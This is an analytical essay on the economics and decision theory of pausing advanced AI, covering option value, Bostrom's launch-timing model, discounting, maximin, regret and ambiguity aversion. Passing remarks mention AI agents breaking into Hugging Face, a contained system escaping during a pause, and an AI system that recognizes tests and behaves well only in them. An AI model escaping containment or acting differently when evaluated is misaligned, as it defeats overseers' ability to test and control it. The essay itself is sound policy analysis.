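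In the launch example, when both risks are small and the tests are perfect, each extra percentage point of preemption risk lowers the expected payoff by 1.32, and each extra point of permanence risk lowers it by 0.72. A government with those payoffs should accept nearly two points of permanence risk to remove one point of preemption risk, or almost two and a half if the tests catch half of uncontrollable systems. This favors agreements over acting alone, as long as the agreements stop rivals. The result would reverse if a treaty mainly held back careful countries while a reckless one continued in secret.

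### Paying for the option to slow down

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,224 signatures when thezvi reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warn that AI research may soon be automated and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They say society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development.

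The letter's signatories do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that people needed a plan for one. Another OpenAI signatory promised to fight to ensure "we don't pause forever". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. About 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had signed by then, according to a rough count that took employee numbers from LinkedIn.

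In the economists' terms, the signatories want to buy an option. The buyer of a financial option pays one price today to get it and another later if she uses it. Here the first price is the cost of building the tools, and the second is the cost of a pause.

Suppose the developers do not yet know how good their tests will be. The tests are equally likely to catch half of uncontrollable systems, which makes a pause worth 42, or none, which makes it worth 12. Without the tools, competition forces everyone to launch, which is worth 20. With them, the developers pause only if the tests turn out to be good, which is worth 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × 20 = 31 on average. The tools are therefore worth up to 11. Committing now to pause regardless of the tests would be worth only 27, so someone can think that commitment would be a mistake and still have good reason to sign.

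The tools can also reduce the value lost by pausing. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make American companies slow down with almost no preparation, but that preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. Without preparation, an international halt might require each country to shut down most of its advanced chips. With preparation, governments could modify the chips to run existing models but not do any training. Suppose an unprepared pause reduced the value of a controllable system by 40 instead of 10. With tests that catch half of uncontrollable systems, waiting would then be worth 18, and the developers would launch.

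The group recommends trying several tools now. Companies could set aside 5% to 20% of their computing power for safety research and publish the results, so that rivals would share any advance in capability. Governments could negotiate access for auditors who work inside the companies, and pay for hardware such as network taps that would let countries check each other's computing centers. Another proposal, *Radical Optionality*, recommends reporting rules and whistleblower protections that it says would not create significant barriers to innovation. Governments can already hold back a single product, but that is far from being able to slow every company at once. According to Fortune (2026), US officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

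Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what the option would cost. The largest direct cost is probably the computing power, since even 5% of a leading company's supply is worth a great deal, though the safety research done with it would have some value even if nobody paused. Nate Soares called the letter "decent by the standards of 2024" but thought it played down the danger, and he doubted that better security measures could contain a superintelligence. If he is right, an option to slow down later is worth little compared with a ban now.

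An option can also have negative value if someone other than its owner decides how to use it. Once a government has the means to slow AI development, later officials can use them for other purposes, such as punishing a company they dislike. The AI Futures Project thinks this danger is greatest under its preferred system, in which outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government would set a limit on that risk. Limits on computing power are cruder, but they would apply to every company alike, so officials would find it harder to hide favoritism.

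## What is lost for good while waiting?

Lifting a pause does not bring back the people who died during it and whom superintelligence might have saved. The launch example accounts for these deaths with a single number, the 10 in value that a controllable system loses while the developers wait. Whether 10 is too high or too low depends mostly on whose interests count. Bostrom argues for a quick launch by counting only people alive now and asking how long and how well they can expect to live.

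### If the choice is now or never

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, he thinks medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching now gives people a longer life on average than never launching if

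(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The limit is so high because a successful launch adds 1,360 years to the average person's life, while a failed one takes away 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%, or to 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

### Waiting while safety improves

This rule leaves out the option of launching later, when safety work has made the launch less dangerous. Waiting has a price, because 1 in 40 people, or 2.5%, die in each year of delay on Bostrom's assumptions. Let m<sub>0</sub> = 1/40 be the yearly death rate before a launch, m<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400 the rate after a successful one, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom finds that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

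(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)/(m<sub>0</sub> + r).

With no safety progress, r is zero and the limit is again 97%. The waits below come from his table, and the second column comes from the formula.

| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
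| None | 97% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favor an early launch, as they did when research improved the developers' tests, because slow work removes too little risk to be worth the deaths and fast work is soon done. If the risk starts at 50%, the formula gives a longest wait of about 9.6 years, when safety work removes 7 or 8% of the risk each year. (One cell of the table, a wait of 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, looks like a misprint. The formula gives about 31.)

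The death rate in this model is too high for short delays. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population, compared with 2.5% in the model. Bostrom gets the higher figure by giving everyone the same yearly chance of dying, based on 40 remaining years of life, although most people alive today are fairly young and unlikely to die soon. If the death rate is 0.75% and safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the formula implies that people should wait until the risk falls to about 6% instead of 19%. Starting from 20%, that would take years instead of eight months, although the death rate would rise as today's population aged.

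### Discounting and risk aversion

Bostrom next discounts later years of life at 3% a year, which makes a life expectancy of 1,400 years worth only about 1.8 times as much as one of 40. He also considers a life after launch that is twice as good as life today. Finally, he allows for people's dislike of gambling with their lives, since few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Each extra year then counts for a little less than the one before, so doubling the discounted value of a life makes it only about 1.7 times as desirable.

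The next table adds these changes one at a time. The waiting times come from Bostrom and are for a risk that falls by 10% a year. The last column gives the highest risk people should accept if they had to choose between launching now and never launching.

| What the calculation includes | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Highest risk, now or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 97% |
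| Also 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 44% |
| Also life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | 72% |
| Also risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 61% |

Discounting has the largest effect when safety progress is slow. With a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, people should launch at once if they don't discount, but wait 29 years if they do. At the extreme, with a risk that starts at 95% and falls by 0.1% a year, they should wait 784 years. Nobody alive today would see that launch, so in practice this means not launching at all.

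Discounting can also favor an early launch. If life would be much better afterwards, an impatient person wants it to begin soon. But this effect is limited. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, people who faced a 50% risk that fell by 10% a year would do better to wait about three and a half years, because waiting raises their chance of getting that life by more than it raises their chance of dying first.

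Risk aversion lengthens the waits, but people still launch at considerable risk. In the last version, people who start with a 50% risk launch when it has fallen to 20.6%. If safety work halved the risk each year, they would launch at 4.2%.

### Pausing after the system exists

Safety work has so far been treated as proceeding at a steady rate, but researchers may learn much faster once they can study the finished system, so Bostrom divides the future into two phases. In the first, nobody can yet build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and researchers can study only weaker systems. The second begins when developers have AGI but have not yet put it into wide use. He assumes that the risk then falls at 70% a year for about 3.6 months and at 25% a year for the next year, after which progress slows again because the easiest problems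 have been solved.

Safety work removes nearly half of the risk in the first 1.3 years after the system exists. The best pause often ends exactly when one of the periods of fast safety progress does. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and safety work removes 10% of the risk each year until then. The best pause, starting once the system exists, is 3.6 months for someone who faces a 20% risk today, 1.3 years at 50%, and three years at 80%.

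If people could also speed up the first phase, many should. In the same scenario, someone with a starting risk of 20% would ideally skip the five years, build the system at once and pause for 1.3 years. They would launch four years earlier, at a risk of about 10% instead of 8%. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The advice depends on the burst of progress, which he assumes but does not measure. It also requires the finished system to stay contained while people study it, unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face. If the system might escape during the pause, some of the safety work should happen earlier.

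### A plan that depends on test results

A fixed launch date makes sense only if nobody learns anything unexpected before launch. Bostrom adds tests to the model, along with uncertainty about the new system's danger. Its risk of causing catastrophe is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Developers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and its probability of failing the test equals its current risk. A system with a 30% risk therefore has a 70% chance of passing.

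Suppose the system already exists, and safety work has reduced the average risk from 50% to 40% by the time of the first test. Under Bayes' rule, a pass lowers this estimate to about 24% and a failure raises it to about 64%. Developers should launch if the estimate is low enough and keep working if it isn't. The best plan is a policy that specifies what to do after each possible result, which does better than any fixed launch date.

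In Bostrom's scenario where the system exists now and progress slows to 5% a year after the burst, the best fixed launch date is 3.9 years away. With tests, the system launches after an average of 1.4 years if its risk began at 1%, and 8.9 years if it began at 99%. The table compares the results for three scenarios.

| Scenario | Average wait without tests | Average wait with tests | Average risk at launch without tests | Average risk at launch with tests | Gain in expected value |
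|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System exists now, later progress 5% a year | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.6% |
| System exists now, later progress 10% a year | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 3.0% |
| System is 20 years away, progress 10% a year | 0.3 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.06% |

In the second scenario, tests lead to earlier launches at a slightly higher average risk, but people are still better off because they no longer wait six years for systems that have repeatedly passed.

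The last column measures quasi-option value, which is small here. Bostrom warns against reading much into that, because his tests are rare and not very sensitive. In the first scenario, developers run only two tests in the first 1.3 years and four in the first 6.3 years. More frequent or more sensitive tests would be worth more. The launch example overstates the value of testing by assuming perfect tests, but it also leaves out what developers gain by improving the system while they test it.

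### Who loses most by waiting

Many people have far more or far less time left than the 40-year average. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. By Bostrom's formula, someone with ten years left should want a launch after about four months, when the risk is 48%, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years, until it is 13%.

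Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of social policy recommend, therefore favors a shorter delay for everyone. He rejects the view that people have had a full life by about seventy and gain little from more years. That view would favor a longer delay, because the young would have the most to lose from a failed launch and the old would have little to gain from a successful one. He rejects it partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

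Better medicine would make waiting easier for everyone. Bostrom thinks delaying a launch by 50 years might make sense if researchers found a treatment that would soon cut deaths from aging by 90%. In one of his scenarios, with a starting risk of 80% and a low discount rate, the best pause lengthens from 6.3 years to 22.5 if the death rate falls to the level it would reach after a successful launch. Some readers complained that he never estimates how likely such advances are without superintelligence. The criticism is fair, because a good chance of them would make his choice between a quick launch and a normal human lifespan much less stark.

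### The same sum with certain deaths

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom could also stand for the share of humanity expected to die in a launch. One reader applied this to a launch that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. The average is 42 years, more than the 40 people would expect without a launch, so the go/no-go rule favors going ahead. Nearly everyone would find that monstrous. Yet the reader argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider Bostrom's gamble worse, because the surviving 3% could have descendants, while a failed gamble would leave nobody alive.

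Bostrom replied that his simple model shows only which choice raises life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing a technology to develop. People who care about equal outcomes might also object to a lottery that left a few people with 1,400 years and the rest with nothing.

His first reply is correct but does not solve the problem. Even with discounting, better lives and risk aversion included, the calculation allows a now-or-never launch with up to a 61% risk of killing everyone, so it would also allow a launch that was certain to kill 60% of people. His other replies help explain what is wrong with such a massacre, but they give no reason to think that a gamble with everyone's life is better than its average outcome suggests.

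### What the calculation leaves out

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He complains that it ignores people not yet born, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people that future generations matter. He also complains that it counts how long and how well people live but not what they want, when many want humanity to continue after their own deaths. He thinks most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, would dismiss the question instead of naming even 1%. He also objects that the paper doesn't mention consent, and would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched advanced AI.

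In the paper, Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because the old want to protect their grandchildren by waiting while the young want to save their grandparents by launching soon. But this covers only people already alive. When readers pressed him online, he said he did not consider the paper's view correct all things considered, but thought it might be one component of a more plausible view and so worth working out.

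Häggström expects that defense and does not accept it. He faults Bostrom for publishing this analysis first and leaving the one that counts future people for later. This complaint concerns priorities and does not show any mistake in the model. Bostrom warns that his paper supports no particular policy, though a reader who remembers only the comparison with surgery could easily miss that.

Even a little concern for later generations can justify a much longer wait. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. With no discounting, people who care only about their own lives should launch after about nine years, when the risk is 32% and their life expectancy is about 774 years. If they would give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait almost 22 years, which would halve the risk to about 16%.

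Consent is harder to apply because a majority could vote to wait even if the old and the sick, who would bear most of the loss, voted against it.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom argued in a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Suppose a good future would last a billion years, with an end date that delay doesn't change, and that each year is equally valuable. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is then worth a hundredth of that future, or ten million years, far more than the few decades lost to a delay.

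This assumes that nothing else destroys humanity during the delay. Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom cites, drops that assumption. A launch that succeeds ends the danger from everything else, such as engineered diseases or nuclear war, so each year of waiting exposes humanity to those dangers for longer. Binder's rule is to wait as long as a year of safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger percentage than the yearly chance that something else causes extinction. If λ is that yearly chance, people should launch once the risk from AI is down to

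λ/(λ + r).

This is nearly the same as Bostrom's formula, with the extinction of humanity in place of the death of an individual. The two moral views therefore differ mainly in the rate at which people lose what they care about while they wait. The table assumes safety work that removes 10% of the risk each year.

| Yearly chance of losing what matters | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
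|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (one person's death, on Bostrom's assumption) | 19% | 5 months | 9 years |
| 1% (humanity in great danger) | 9% | 8 years | 17 years |
| 0.1% (humanity fairly safe) | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |
| 0.01% (humanity very safe) | 0.1% | 51 years | 59 years |

Someone who counts future people should usually wait decades longer, but not ten million years, because safety work can make the risk from AI low long before that. If safety progress stopped, launching would at some point become the better choice under the model, however dangerous AI was, because a constant background risk (λ) would eventually end humanity. Leaders who fear losing a war or dying in office have a higher λ than humanity as a whole, so they will tend to launch too soon.

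The Effective Altruism Forum post *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* says that delay tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other risks, and to raise it otherwise. That is a reasonable first guess, but Binder's rule adds that the risk from AI must also be falling, because a large risk that nobody is reducing gives no reason to launch later instead of now.

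### When nobody knows how fast safety research works

All these rules require people to know how quickly safety work reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator can promise without knowing that rate. The regulator wants to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below roughly 1% and to delay no advance in capability by more than 12 months, because by then a rival would have caught up.

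In Gan's scenario, the strongest model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if nobody did any safety research. Researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. At the central estimate, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company puts all its computing power into safety, so the work takes at least 17 months. Development at full speed takes 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more, which gives the company 30 months. The regulator can keep its promises on both the ceiling and the deadline only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the estimate.

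Gan's preferred plan is for the company to do only safety research at first, then follow its original development path. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after a year it could repeat the path with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety. If safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to work, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. If research is as productive as the central estimate, 7.5 months of safety work are enough and customers lose 4.1%.

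These figures are based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, not measurements, and Gan counts the loss to customers separately from the danger without converting one into the other. The loss to customers is also far smaller than the one Bostrom describes, because it is temporarily worse service rather than deaths. But Gan includes a danger that is missing from the launch example. A pause stops the danger of building a stronger model, but the danger from running the present ones continues for as long as the pause lasts.

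### How much delay the launch example allows

In the launch example, let c be the value that a controllable system loses while the developers wait. Waiting is better than launching now if

0.8 × (100 − c) − 0.2 × (1 − s) × 300 > 20,

or c < 75s. With perfect tests, waiting is better as long as it costs less than 75, which is three quarters of the system's value. If the tests catch half of uncontrollable systems, the limit is 37.5, and if they catch a quarter, it is about 19. The original cost of 10 is well below all of these.

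But a loss of 300 favors one moral view, because it makes a failed launch three times as bad as a successful one is good. On Bostrom's simplest assumptions, the average person loses 40 years of life if the launch fails and gains 1,360 if it succeeds, so if success is worth 100, failure is worth only about −3. For a loss of L, waiting is better if c is less than sL/4. With Bostrom's figures, that limit is about 0.7 even with perfect tests.

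The table converts these limits into time by assuming that a controllable system loses a fixed share of its remaining value each year. The chance that the system is uncontrollable stays at 20%.

| Whose interests count | Loss if the launch fails (success = 100) | Value lost each year | Longest wait, perfect tests | Longest wait, tests that catch half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now, no discounting | 3 | 2.5% | 3.5 months | under 2 months |
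| People alive now, 3% discounting, life twice as good after launch | 39 | 5.5% | 1.9 years | 11 months |
| Future people as well, humanity fairly safe | 300 | 0.1% | about 1,400 years | 470 years |

The loss from delay is large for someone who counts only people alive now and expects a successful launch to extend their lives enormously, but small for someone who gives future generations equal weight and thinks humanity is fairly safe in the meantime. The 300 in the last row is just an example, and many people who hold that view would choose a much larger number.

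Discounting increases the loss from each year of delay but still allows a longer wait, because it reduces the value of the gains from AI much more than the value of the life people already have. The waits in the first two rows are also shorter than many of Bostrom's because the developers in those rows only find out whether the system is safe and don't make it safer. Even on the view least favorable to delay, a good test is worth waiting a few weeks or months for.

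## Does the asymmetry settle worst-case comparisons?

Most of the calculations so far have compared average outcomes. Many people who want to delay advanced AI instead ask how bad the result could be and whether developers have any right to risk it. They often add that people can lift a pause but cannot take back a launch, as if this strengthened their argument. It does under some worst-case rules, but under maximin, the best known of them, the fact that a pause can be lifted makes no difference.

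In the launch example, the developers can launch now, wait and launch only if the system passes its tests, or never launch. The payoffs and the 20% chance of an uncontrollable system stay the same. The table scores each choice under four rules, and lists waiting separately for each detection rate s. The highest score is best in every column except regret, where the lowest is best.

| Choice | Expected value | Worst outcome (maximin) | Largest regret | Risk-weighted expected utility |
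|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 20 | −300 | 300 | −44 |
| Never launch | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Wait, s = 0 | 12 | −300 | 300 | −50 |
| Wait, s = 0.1 | 18 | −300 | 270 | −41 |
| Wait, s = 0.25 | 27 | −300 | 225 | −26 |
| Wait, s = 0.5 | 42 | −300 | 150 | 1 |
| Wait, s = 0.75 | 57 | −300 | 75 | 28 |
| Wait, s = 1 | 72 | 0 | 10 | 58 |

Under expected value, waiting is the best choice once s exceeds about 0.13, and never launching is always worse than waiting. Each of the other three rules can favor never launching.

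### Why maximin favors a ban

The worst outcome is 0 if the developers never launch and −300 if they launch now. It is also −300 if they wait, because the tests may miss an uncontrollable system. Cutting the share of uncontrollable systems that the tests miss from half to one in a thousand doesn't change this ranking. Only perfect tests would change it, and waiting would then tie with never launching.

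Someone who follows maximin therefore gains nothing from being able to lift a pause, because lifting it permits a later launch, which in this example is the only way waiting can lead to catastrophe. If anything, this person should want a pause that nobody can lift.

So two popular arguments for delay support different policies. If the reason to pause is that people can reverse a mistaken pause, they should run tests and launch if the results are good enough. If the reason is that nobody may risk the worst outcome, they should ban the launch until someone proves the system safe. Anyone who uses both arguments has to decide whether to launch a system that has passed imperfect tests. If the tests catch half of uncontrollable systems, one that passes still has an 11% chance of being uncontrollable, more than the 10% risk that some supporters of delay call irresponsible.

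Maximin also ignores how likely the loss is and, in this example, how large it is. The developers would have to refuse a system with one chance in a billion of being uncontrollable, and they would have to refuse even if the loss were 1 instead of 300.

### If never launching could also end in catastrophe

A world without advanced AI still faces dangers such as engineered diseases and nuclear war. Suppose one of these could strike after the second period and do as much harm as an uncontrollable system, and that a controllable system, launched now or later, would prevent it. The worst outcome of never launching is then −300, the same as for launching now. Waiting has the same worst outcome, even with perfect tests, because the developers might shelve an uncontrollable system and then face the other danger without a controllable one. Maximin therefore ranks all three choices equally.

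One way to break the tie is to compare the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on. There are six cases, because the system can be controllable, uncontrollable and caught, or uncontrollable and missed, and the other danger may or may not strike in each. Launching now ends in catastrophe in four cases, while never launching and waiting each do so in three. In their respective remaining cases, never launching gives 0 each time and waiting gives 0, 90 and 90, so waiting ranks first.

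But we could also divide the missed systems into those that hid their faults and those with faults nobody thought to test for. There are then eight cases, and waiting ends in catastrophe in five of them, compared with four for never launching. Never launching now looks better, although nothing about the world has changed. Counting cases without weighing them can therefore favor either option, depending on how finely we divide the possibilities.

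A more sensible tie-breaker is to choose the option with the lowest probability of the worst outcome. If the other danger would strike with probability h, never launching ends in catastrophe with probability h and launching now with probability 0.2. Waiting for tests that catch half of uncontrollable systems ends in catastrophe with probability 0.1 + 0.1h. Waiting therefore has a lower probability of catastrophe than launching now unless h is 1, and a lower one than never launching if h is above about 11%. But people usually turn to maximin because they think they have no usable probabilities. If they trust their probabilities enough to break a tie, they need a reason for ignoring them otherwise.

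A small change in the payoffs would also break the tie. If the other danger were slightly worse than an uncontrollable system, at −301, maximin would favor launching now, since both alternatives could end at −301. If it were slightly less bad, at −299, maximin would favor a ban unless the tests were perfect. The choice between an immediate launch and a ban would therefore depend on which of two ways of ending civilization was slightly worse, which nobody can measure.

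### Regret gives the pause some credit

Minimax regret compares each choice with the best one for the same kind of system. If the system is controllable, launching now is best, so never launching has a regret of 100. Waiting has a regret of only 10, because the developers can lift the pause. If the system is uncontrollable, never launching is best, so launching now has a regret of 300. Waiting has a regret of 300(1 − s), averaged over the possible test results.

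Waiting is better than never launching when 300(1 − s) is below 100, which means s is above two thirds. Below that, the rule favors never launching. Unlike maximin, the rule counts the reversibility of a pause as an advantage. If nobody could lift the pause, waiting would have the same regret as never launching.

The threshold depends on the size of the loss but not on the probability that the system is uncontrollable. If launching an uncontrollable system caused a loss of 1,000, the tests would have to catch more than 90% of such systems, even if the chance of the system being uncontrollable were one in a billion.

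Averaging over test results assumes that the developers know how often their tests fail, which nobody has measured. If they instead treated a missed system as possible but with unknown odds, waiting would have a regret of 300 whenever s was below 1, and the rule would favor a ban, as maximin does. Adding or removing an option can also change the ranking, because the rule measures regret against the best option on the list.

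### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Lara Buchak, a philosopher, has proposed a rule that uses probabilities but lets people care more about bad outcomes than their probabilities suggest. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, explain how it works. Start with the worst outcome, then add each possible improvement over it, multiplied by a weight. In an ordinary expected value, the weight is the probability of doing at least that well. For launching now, this gives −300 + 0.8 × 400 = 20, the same answer as before. Buchak's rule applies a function to the probability first. If the function squares it, launching now is worth

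−300 + 0.8² × 400 = −44.

Waiting is worth

−300 + (0.8 + 0.2s)² × 300 + 0.8² × 90,

which is above 0 when s exceeds about 0.49. Below that, the developers should never launch.

Squaring is only one possible function, and a milder one leads to less extreme recommendations. If the developers raise probabilities to the power 1.5 instead, launching now is worth about −14, and waiting is better than never launching once s exceeds about 0.26.

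Many people's choices between lotteries have this pattern. In a version of a problem by the economist Maurice Allais, someone chooses between $1,000 for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of $2,000, an 89% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain $1,000. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $2,000 to an 11% chance of $1,000. No assignment of utilities to these sums makes both choices maximize expected utility. If probabilities are squared and each dollar is worth the same, the certain $1,000 beats the first lottery by 1,000 to about 990, and the 10% chance of $2,000 beats the 11% chance of $1,000 by 20 to about 12.

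### Turning down free tests

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximizes expected utility should never turn down free evidence before making a decision, if she will interpret it correctly. This is also why quasi-option value is never negative, but both results can fail under Buchak's rule.

Suppose the developers use squared probabilities and their tests catch 47% of uncontrollable systems. Without tests, they would never launch, which is worth 0. With tests, a system that passed would have an 88.3% chance of being controllable, and launching it would then be worth

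−300 + 0.883² × 390 ≈ 4.

So they would launch it. But before the tests, the plan of launching if the system passes is worth about −2.6. They know they would carry out this plan if they had the results, so they would give up as much as 2.6 to avoid the tests.

This happens when s is between about 0.44 and 0.49, a narrow range in this example. Still, the developers would have a reason to oppose research that costs them nothing, and to prefer a ban that binds their successors over a pause that officials could lift when the results came in.

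Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, traces such cases to misleading evidence, which leads people to a worse choice than they would have made without it. Passed tests are evidence of this kind when the system is in fact uncontrollable. Helpful results always at least make up for misleading ones on average, which is enough for someone who maximizes expected value but may not be for someone who gives bad outcomes extra weight.

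The developers could avoid the problem by deciding before the tests to shelve the system whatever the results, and sticking to that decision. But Campbell-Moore and Salow call this a somewhat trivial way to rescue the value of evidence, and here the tests would have no effect on the decision. Campbell-Moore and Salow also argue that if Buchak's attitude to risk is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even for someone who cares only about having accurate beliefs.

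### Several estimates instead of one

In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a less extreme version of maximin for people who have several probability estimates and can't choose among them. Someone using this rule calculates each option's expected value under every estimate and judges the option by the lowest result.

Suppose the developers think the chance of an uncontrollable system could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. Every option that includes a launch has its lowest value at 30%. At that estimate, launching now is worth −20 and waiting is worth 90s − 27, so the developers should wait if s is above 0.3 and never launch if it is lower. The rule is consistent over time here, because 30% is the worst estimate both before and after the tests.

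Worst-case comparisons become difficult when different estimates are worst for different options. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) show this in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* with an urn based on a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. The urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown mixture. A player can win 10 by betting on black or yellow, or by betting on red or yellow. A cautious player values each bet by its worst case. If there are no yellow balls, the first bet has only a one-in-three chance of winning, so she values it at 3.33. The second has a two-in-three chance whatever the mixture, so she values it at 6.67 and plans to choose it.

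Someone then draws a ball and tells her whether it is yellow. If it is not, she must choose between black and red. The chance that it is black is now between one third and 1, and the chance that it is red is between 0 and two thirds. Because she judges each option by its lowest estimate, she abandons her plan and switches to black. Her choices together amount to the bet that she valued at only 3.33.

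If she does not foresee this, she can lose money for certain. She might pay a small fee for the red-or-yellow bet and then end up with black or yellow, which she could have had for nothing. If she does foresee it, she would pay up to 3.33 not to hear whether the ball is yellow. She could also force herself to follow her original plan, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein construct a case where her later choice between red and black would then depend on whether she had already spent money she could not recover. They think a rational person would find any of these behaviours embarrassing.

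The bet on red or yellow is attractive because its two unknown chances add up to a known one. AI policy could have the same structure. Suppose experts agree on the combined chance that criminals will steal a model or that it will escape, but disagree about how much of that chance comes from each. A safeguard against both would look good to a government that judges by the lowest estimate. If the government then learned that theft was no longer possible, it might switch to a different policy, even though the news contained nothing bad.

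Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, had already proposed a remedy: enlarge the set of estimates until the player's later choices always agree with her earlier plans. They admit that this has a drawback in Ellsberg's example. The urn has 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, the chance of blue is between one sixth and one half, and the player will learn whether the drawn ball is green. To remain consistent, she has to act as if the chance of red could be anything from 20% to about 56%, although she knows it is exactly one third. With these wider estimates, she no longer prefers a bet on blue or green, which has a known two-in-three chance of winning, to a bet on red or green, whose chance might be only one in two.

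The right set of estimates also depends on the order in which information will arrive. If the player will learn whether the ball is red instead, her estimates need no correction. Epstein and Schneider think their method works well in economics and finance, where people naturally form expectations one step ahead. It seems harder to apply to a pause on AI, because nobody can list in advance the tests, incidents and discoveries that will occur, let alone their order. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object more generally that a theory of rational choice should guide choices whatever information arrives, including the kinds that cause the theory problems.

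In *Two out of three ain't bad*, the economist Marciano Siniscalchi replies that these results reflect trade-offs that arise naturally when people do not know the odds. On that view, a person who refuses free information isn't necessarily confused. The dispute is partly about which of three things to give up, because a person can't always be cautious about unknown odds, follow her plans and respond only to the facts in front of her.

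Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people are cautious about such urns out of habit. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet with unclear odds often knows more than the person who accepts it, or can rig the result. Caution is therefore sensible against an opponent, but a mistake with an urn that nobody has rigged. An AI system that recognizes tests and behaves well in them is something like an opponent, because its behavior changes what the results mean. Developers facing such a system have a better reason for caution than a dislike of unclear odds, and they should reduce their estimate of s, which they can do while still maximizing expected value.

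### When nobody knows the odds

Maximin looks most reasonable when nobody can say how likely the worst outcome is. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. Sunstein (2024), in *We simply do not know*, sees no basis for saying whether the probability that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin, which picks the option with the least bad worst outcome, suitable when people cannot rely on any probabilities, care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, used these conditions to defend precaution against threats such as climate change. In his example, you choose between an option that pays $100 or gets you shot and one that pays $50 or gets you a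 slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the chances, taking the first option seems foolhardy.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible. Otherwise, maximin would forbid almost everything, because someone can imagine a disaster after any action. But nuclear war and engineered diseases are also credible threats, so the condition does not prevent a tie when a world without advanced AI has its own catastrophes.

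For AI, the condition about gains is the hardest to meet. In the example, never launching a controllable system gives up 100, and on Bostrom's figures the loss to people alive today would be enormous. Sunstein accepts that the argument for maximin is close to trivial when a precaution sacrifices almost nothing, and that avoiding the worst cases from AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains". Other writers had given genetically modified crops and nuclear power as cases for maximin, and he says both examples now look badly out of date. He takes this as a warning about applying the rule to particular problems, but he doesn't think it undermines the general idea.

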